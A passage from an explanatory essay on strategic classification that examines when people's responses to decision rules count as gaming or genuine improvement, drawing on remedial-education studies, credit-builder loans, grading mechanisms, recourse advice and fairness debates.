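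The trials also can't show that moving up was good for everyone. In English, 37.1% of students in the moved-up group passed when the college used the test alone, compared with 44.7% when it used multiple measures. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, moving up could have caused anywhere from 7.6% to 44.7% of them to pass when they otherwise wouldn't have, and it could have kept as many as 37.1% from passing.

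Litschwartz and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that students with lower school grades were "at a minimum not harmed" by direct placement. The averages behind this claim also look odd. Under test-only placement, 44% of students with school averages below 3.0 passed college-level English, compared with 30% of those above 3.0. One would expect the opposite, so the columns may be swapped.

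The benefit also depended on the colleges and the outcome. Moving up in English raised the pass rate by 14.9 points in Minnesota and Wisconsin but only 5.0 points in New York. The estimated effect on earning a credential or transferring to a four-year college was better in New York (+2.2 points, compared with −0.1 in Minnesota and Wisconsin), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The trials can't show whether remedial courses help the least prepared students, because both rules sent those students to remedial courses. The trials therefore don't contradict the promising results for Tennessee's lowest writing course. In Texas and the large city, as in Tennessee, the harm varies with preparation, and better-prepared students seem to lose more. But the Texas and large-city studies didn't find that remediation helped anyone, so the evidence that it harms some students more than others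 is much stronger than the evidence that it helps some and harms others.

### An extra class in middle school

Remedial courses for younger pupils had quite different effects in Florida. In *The Effects of Middle School Remediation on Postsecondary Success*, Özek (2021) studied a large urban district where pupils who scored below the proficiency cutoff in reading generally had to take a remedial English class the next year. They took it on top of their ordinary English class, which gave them nearly an hour more English a day. They also had slightly smaller classes and more effective teachers, but weaker classmates.

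Pupils just below the cutoff scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in reading that year, but the gain faded over the next two years. Even so, taking the class made them 2.7 percentage points more likely to go to college and 3.7 points more likely to earn a degree, from a base of about 9%. Many pupils left the data before the end of school, which could have distorted these results, but Özek presents evidence that it didn't.

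This is almost the reverse of gaming. Reading scores, the proxy, rose only briefly, but the outcomes that matter improved years later. A school that judged the class by reading scores two years later would have concluded that it had not worked.

The contrast with college also shows that "taking a remedial course" is too broad a description to judge as one action. Pupils took the Florida class in addition to their ordinary English lessons, mostly in place of music or physical education, while the college courses delayed work that counted towards a degree. Someone who thinks gaming is a property of the action can fairly treat these as two different actions. But that doesn't explain why being sent to the same remedial courses in the large city set some students back more than others.

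### Whether students were gaming

Few of the students in these studies took remedial courses to look better prepared to a classifier. Colleges and schools assigned students to the courses because their scores were low. The studies are therefore better evidence of how a course's effects vary among students than of strategic behaviour. If a college began to reward students for taking a remedial course, the volunteers might gain more or less from it than the students whom colleges now assign.

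Another programme in Tennessee, called SAILS, comes closer to strategic behaviour. Pupils who scored below 19 on the maths section of the ACT could take an online remedial course in their last year of high school. Those who completed its five modules did not have to take remedial maths at the state's community colleges. Pupils therefore had a reason to choose the course even if they didn't expect to learn from it.

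Kane, Boatman and colleagues (2021) used regression discontinuity to evaluate the SAILS scheme in *Is College Remediation a Barrier or a Boost?* Vanderbilt University's *SAILS math remediation eliminated students’ delay in entering college-level courses* (2018) reports that students could start college-level courses without delay, but their maths achievement didn't increase. Participants were 29 percentage points more likely to enrol in college maths in their first year, according to *Study on SAILS Program Recommends Better Remediation, Support for Students* in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education.

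On average, pupils cleared the requirement without getting better at maths. This fits the definition of gaming, although the state had invited them to do it and many may have worked hard. But the multiple-measures trials suggest that some students sent to remedial maths could pass a college-level course without it. For pupils like these, SAILS corrected a placement that was too low. Completing the modules made others look readier than they were, and they may have struggled in the college course.

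The average also can't rule out that SAILS taught some pupils a lot while others would have learned more from a different maths class.

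## Designing one rule for people who respond differently

A credit-builder loan seems to help some borrowers and set others back, but a lender usually publishes one rule for everybody. The lender has to decide how many points to give for taking the loan, even if taking it is improvement for one applicant and gaming for another.

### One grading scheme for different students

In *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (2020), Alon, Dobson and colleagues ask when a single rule can steer different people towards good behaviour. They start from Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of a student dividing her effort among activities, but let each student turn effort into marks at her own rates. The teacher sees only the marks and looks for one grading formula that gets every student to stick to a list of acceptable activities. The formula must never give a lower grade for higher marks.

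Suppose there are two students. If the first spends all her effort studying, she gains 4 points on the test and p points on homework. If she spends it all cheating, she gains 9 points on homework and none on the test. For the second student, the test and homework gains are swapped, so studying brings him p points on the test and 4 on homework, and cheating brings him 9 on the test and none on homework.

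| Value of p | Formula that gets both to study | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Add the two marks | Studying earns 10 points and cheating earns 9 |
| 4 | Take the lower of the two marks | Any cheating reduces the lower mark |
| 1 | None | Each student can cheat and beat the other's honest marks |

When p is 1, the first student gets 4 on the test and 1 on homework if she only studies. If she cheats half the time, she gets 2 and 5, which are both higher than the second student's honest marks of 1 and 4. The teacher can therefore keep her honest only by giving her honest marks a better grade than his. But the second student can beat her honest marks in the same way, so to keep him honest the teacher must also give his honest marks a better grade than hers, which is impossible.

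Alon and colleagues say that one student can "imitate" another if she can match or beat the other's honest marks by doing something unacceptable. A suitable formula exists unless some students form a circle in which each can imitate the next and at least one can beat the next student's honest marks. Without such a circle, the teacher can rank the students by who can imitate whom and give the better imitators higher grades for honest work.

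Finding the formula can still be hard. The table shows eight versions of the problem. "NP-complete" means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

| Teacher's goal | Any formula that never penalizes higher marks | A weighted sum of the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Every student divides her effort in one specified way | Fast | Fast |
| Every student sticks to acceptable activities | Fast for a fixed number of marks, otherwise NP-complete | Fast for a fixed number of marks, otherwise NP-complete |
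| As many students as possible divide their effort in one specified way | NP-complete, even with two marks | Fast for a fixed number of marks, otherwise NP-complete |
| As many students as possible stick to acceptable activities | NP-complete, even with two marks | Fast for a fixed number of marks, otherwise NP-complete |

A weighted sum is easier to find but can do much worse. In one of the paper's examples, no weighted sum gets more than one student to behave well, no matter how many students there are, while a more flexible formula gets all of them to do so.

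In this model, the list of acceptable activities is the same for everyone. A credit line is harder to handle because it may be good for one applicant and bad for another. The reasoning about imitation still applies. Suppose two applicants have identical files, and a new card would improve one applicant and harm the other. To avoid discouraging the first, the lender must score the file with the card at least as high as the file without it. To avoid tempting the second, it must score the file with the card no higher. The only rule that meets both conditions leaves the score unchanged when the card is added. Any other rule discourages the first applicant or tempts the second, unless the lender can tell them apart.

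### Four responses

The lender could reward the credit line for everyone, reward it only for people with certain recorded features, recommend different actions to different people, or ignore the line and measure repayment more directly. The table shows the effects of this choice for the first mix of a thousand applicants, half of whom are already in debt, assuming that people open the line only when the lender rewards or recommends it.

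| Rule | Open the line | Improved | Harmed | Repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 550 |
| Reward for everyone | 1,000 | 300 | 150 | 700 |
| Reward only for people without debt | 500 | 280 | 20 | 810 |
| Perfect advice for each person | 300 | 300 | 0 | 850 |

**Rewarding the action by its average effect** is the simplest response. The lender can learn from one good experiment that the line raises repayment by 15 points on average, and it can publish the reward in a sentence. But the reward leads 150 people who would otherwise have repaid to default, and the lender has to repeat the experiment whenever different people start to respond.

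**One option is to reward the action only in combination with recorded features.** If the lender rewards the line only for people without debt, 110 more people repay than if it rewards the line for everyone. The number harmed falls from 150 to 20, and only 20 of the 300 improvements are lost. These figures depend on debt being a good guide to how people respond, which the lender would have to establish first.

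Burke and colleagues propose something similar for credit-builder loans, because credit scores in their trial rose among people with little instalment borrowing and fell among people with a lot. They suggest that sellers market the loans to the first group and screen out, or at least discourage, the second. They think it might be enough to check whether someone already has instalment debt.

A credit union may have little reason to check. The one in the trial didn't look at applicants' credit reports, and the researchers found little evidence that the loan hurt its business. Other lenders probably bore much of the cost of the extra missed payments.

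If credit bureaus listed these loans separately, as the researchers propose, a scoring company could give points for a credit-builder loan only to people without other instalment debts. That would make the loan less tempting to people it is likely to hurt, even if sellers did no screening.

**The lender could recommend different actions to different people**, advising those without debt to open a credit line and those in debt to pay some of it off. An adviser can also ask about things that aren't on file, such as whether someone's wages often come late. But good advice requires knowing how several actions would affect each kind of person, while rewarding one action requires knowing only how that action would affect them.

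People also differ in what they can do. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) examines this with partly simulated loan data in which each person can change only two features, and which two tends to vary by group. Disparities between the groups grew when the researchers took these limits into account. The paper argues that personalized advice reveals such disparities rather than causing them, because standard advice would have included steps that some people couldn't take.

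**A designer can drop the feature and measure the outcome more directly.** The lender could ignore new credit lines, give every applicant a small first loan, and base larger loans on whether they repay it. It then wouldn't need to decide whether opening a line was gaming, because it only needs to know whether an applicant will repay, whatever the reason.

Ignoring the line would also let applicants decide whether they need one. In the first mix, 850 people would repay if those the line would improve opened one and those it would harm did not, but only 400 would repay if both groups did the opposite.

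This response is expensive, because some people will default on the first loan, and the lender has to wait to find out who. Applicants may also game the new rule by repaying a small loan just to qualify for a large one. And the lender loses whatever information the dropped feature provided, as Avery and colleagues found with authorized-user accounts. An applicant whose new card corrected a score that was too low would again be wrongly rejected, unless she could prove herself by repaying the small loan.

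### Whether advice still works once people follow it

Advice can stop working if enough people take it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for software jobs. The company tells rejected applicants that they could earn a master's degree or become more active on GitHub. Some tools generate GitHub activity automatically, so if many applicants use them, activity will no longer indicate skill. Once the company retrains its model on recent applicants, GitHub activity will no longer improve an applicant's chances, and the company may reject people who did what it advised.

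König and colleagues call advice "performatively valid" if people who follow it and would then have been accepted by the old model are also accepted by the retrained one. This must hold no matter how much of the new data comes from people who took the advice. They prove that, if there are no hidden confounders, advice can fail this test for only two reasons. Either it tells people to change a symptom, such as GitHub activity, or the original decision or the advice itself depended on a symptom.

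The second problem can arise even when the advice is to change a cause. In their example, half of all applicants have a degree. Each applicant has a hidden level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone is active on GitHub except unqualified people without a degree. The model accepts anyone whose features indicate at least a 50% chance of being qualified.

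1. The model accepts degree-holders, because 55% of them are qualified. It rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have autonomy of 0.55 or less.
2. The rejected applicants all earn degrees. Only those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified, which is 10/55, or about 18%.
3. The company retrains its model on 1,000 records, 200 of them from people who followed the advice. The other 800 records include 400 original degree-holders, of whom 220 are qualified. Only about 36 of the 200 new degree-holders are.
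4. Among all 600 people with degrees, 256 are now qualified, or 43%. The retrained model rejects them all, including those who had a degree from the start.

A degree is a cause of being qualified, so the causal-feature rule would count earning one as improvement. But the effect of a degree depends on autonomy, so fewer than one in five of these applicants become qualified by earning one. An adviser who relied on the 55% figure for the whole population would badly overestimate their chances.

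Advice that changes only causes is safe under either of two conditions. One is that the hidden influences change before the person reapplies. For example, König and colleagues describe a psychiatric patient asking for a day outside, whose risk depends partly on that day's weather. The other, roughly, is that people's features carry the same information about the hidden influences before and after they act. This is true in many standard models, including those that add the hidden influences to the effect of the features or multiply the two. Neither condition holds in the degree example, because autonomy stays the same and GitHub activity is informative about it only before someone has a degree.

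The researchers also tested counterfactual explanations, causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse on five kinds of simulated data and a model fitted to college-admissions records. The first two methods aim only at acceptance. In the college data, acceptance rates for people who followed either one fell by nearly 80% after retraining. Acceptance rates under improvement-focused recourse didn't change in any setting. The researchers had deliberately made symptoms easier to change than causes, so the first two methods always recommended changing the symptom. The experiments therefore show that such advice can fail badly, but they don't measure how often it would in practice.

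They advise companies to recommend only actions that can improve someone's qualifications. If an action affects people differently, a lender should also check how many people who follow its advice repay their loans.

### When people manipulate the features used for targeting

A rule that rewards applicants for opening a credit line only if they have no debt gives them a reason to hide their debts. Someone could move a balance to a relative's card, open the credit line, and move the balance back after getting the loan.

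In this situation, it can be better to give the reward at random, as Munro (2022) shows in *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic*. His main example is an online shop that wants to give a coupon only to reluctant customers. Half of its customers buy with or without a coupon. The other half, the reluctant ones, buy 75% of the time with a coupon and never without one. The shop earns $10 on a sale without a coupon and $5 on a sale with one. Reluctant customers always leave the product in their online basket for a while. Other customers will do the same to get a $5 coupon if they don't mind the delay too much.

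| | Coupon for everyone who waits | Coupon for 75% of those who wait |
|---|---|---|
| Keen customers who pretend to be reluctant | 50% | 37.5% |
| Profit per keen customer | $7.50 | $8.59 |
| Profit per reluctant customer | $3.75 | $2.81 |
| Average profit per customer | $5.63 | $5.70 |

With the lottery, the shop makes fewer sales to reluctant customers, but keen customers have less reason to imitate them. Under the 75% rule, a coupon still raises profit by $1.36 on average among the people who wait. The shop does better by not giving one to all of them, because then more keen customers would wait too.

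Randomizing doesn't always help. In Munro's second example, a firm offers a product upgrade to customers who complete a training course. Only sophisticated customers take the course to get the offer, and they also bring the firm more profit when they get it, so the best rule is to make the offer to everyone who completes the course. Roughly, a firm has no reason to randomize if its reward has a positive average effect on the people who are only just willing to change their behaviour to get it.

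A shop can't learn which situation it is in from an ordinary experiment that gives coupons to random customers, because customers have no reason to wait if waiting doesn't affect their chances. Munro therefore proposes trying different rules on successive batches of customers and using each result to choose the next rule. A lender could do the same, but each trial would take far longer because the lender must wait for people to repay or default. The lender would also have to explain to some applicants that they met every condition for the reward but lost a lottery.

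Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, studies how far to raise the cutoff instead of using lotteries. For example, a public agency might offer a subsidized credit-building programme to people it expects to benefit. An applicant could raise her predicted benefit by becoming an authorized user on someone else's account. Bong assumes that every such manipulation is pure gaming, meaning that it changes the applicant's file but not the programme's effect on her.

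If nobody manipulated, the agency would accept everyone with a predicted benefit above zero. Suppose every applicant is willing to raise her prediction by up to 0.5 to get in. The agency can correct for this by moving the cutoff to 0.5, which admits the same people as before. However, many of them now have to manipulate their files to get into a programme that was meant for them. Bong's measure of welfare leaves out the burden this puts on them.

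A single correction no longer works if some groups find manipulation easier than others. In a simulation, members of three groups can raise their predictions by up to 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35 respectively. A cutoff of 0.90 keeps out everyone whom the programme would harm on average. But people who can add only 0.35 then need an original prediction of at least 0.55, so the agency turns away many people who would benefit. The table compares five rules. All amounts are averages per person, in units of the programme's effect.

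| Rule | Cutoff | Total benefit | Harm from accepting the wrong people | Benefit lost by rejecting the right people | Loss in the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.163 | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0.168 |
| Highest total benefit | 0.77 | 0.285 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Avoid harm | 0.90 | 0.283 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.073 |
| Smallest loss in the worst-off group | 0.63 | 0.277 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
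| Separate cutoff for each group | Varies | 0.297 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

The three goals conflict, since avoiding harm nearly triples the loss in the worst-off group compared with the rule that protects that group best. But in this simulation, the choice among them matters much less than correcting the rule at all, because all three shared cutoffs recover most of the benefit that the uncorrected rule loses. Separate cutoffs do best on almost every measure, although Bong notes that the law may restrict them.

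"Harm" here means a negative conditional average effect, so even the rule that avoids harm could accept some people whom the programme hurts. The assumption of pure gaming is also restrictive. It fits paid piggybacking, but a person who qualifies by paying off her debts may benefit more from the programme than she would have before, and a higher cutoff treats her effort as manipulation. Bong leaves such cases to future work.

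### The objection from equal treatment

Two applicants who open the same card on the same day may expect the same credit for it. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) argues that people mostly compare themselves with others like them and expect similar chances of success. It also proves that a rule can treat groups equally while treating similar individuals differently. Alon and colleagues look for a single formula for everyone, partly because they think fairness requires it.

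A rule based on recorded features also disadvantages some people because of how others would respond. In the first mix, the credit line would harm 130 of the 500 people in debt. If the lender gives no one in debt points for the line, the other 370 lose the points too. Of these, 270 would repay with the line, including 20 who would repay only because of it. One of them could reasonably complain that the lender has judged her by other people's spending habits.

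But a uniform rule can do more damage to the people it is meant to treat equally. If lenders rewarded credit-builder loans regardless of other debts, they would encourage heavily indebted people to take a loan that, on average, caused people like them to miss payments. They could decline, but people don't always know what will help them. In the trial, those who took the loan weren't especially likely to benefit from it.

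Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, where different people face different rules, from disparate impact, where the same rule has unequal results. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) identifies conditions under which giving everyone the same rewards and penalties necessarily produces disparate impact once people respond. Even an ordinary cutoff treats similar people differently. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that two people with similar qualifications may need very different amounts of effort to get the same decision if one of them starts just below the cutoff.

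The complaint about judging applicants by other people's habits also applies to the uniform rule. A lender that rewards the line for everyone because the line raises repayment by 15 points on average is judging each applicant by the average response of all thousand. If the lender takes debt into account, it still judges each applicant by an average, but one drawn from people more like her.

The objection is therefore weak against a rule that uses debt, because debt is part of the applicant's own finances and she can change it. It is much stronger against separate cutoffs for groups that people can't leave, such as those in Bong's model, even though those cutoffs performed best in his simulation.

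A lender can also reduce the unfairness by giving people in debt another way to earn the same points, such as paying down what they owe. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) offers two standards for checking such alternatives. Following the advice should get similar proportions of each group accepted, and each group should have the same number of actions that work. Neither standard accounts for how many people needed advice. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) gives the example of one group with 100 rejected people and a total effort of 10, and another with 1,000 rejected people and a total effort of 100. The effort per rejected person is the same, but ten times as many people in the second group have to make it.

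Both standards also count acceptances rather than improvements, so the lender would have to check separately whether people who took each route repaid. Equal points wouldn't make the routes equally easy, because opening a card takes a few minutes, while someone short of money might need a year to pay off $900.
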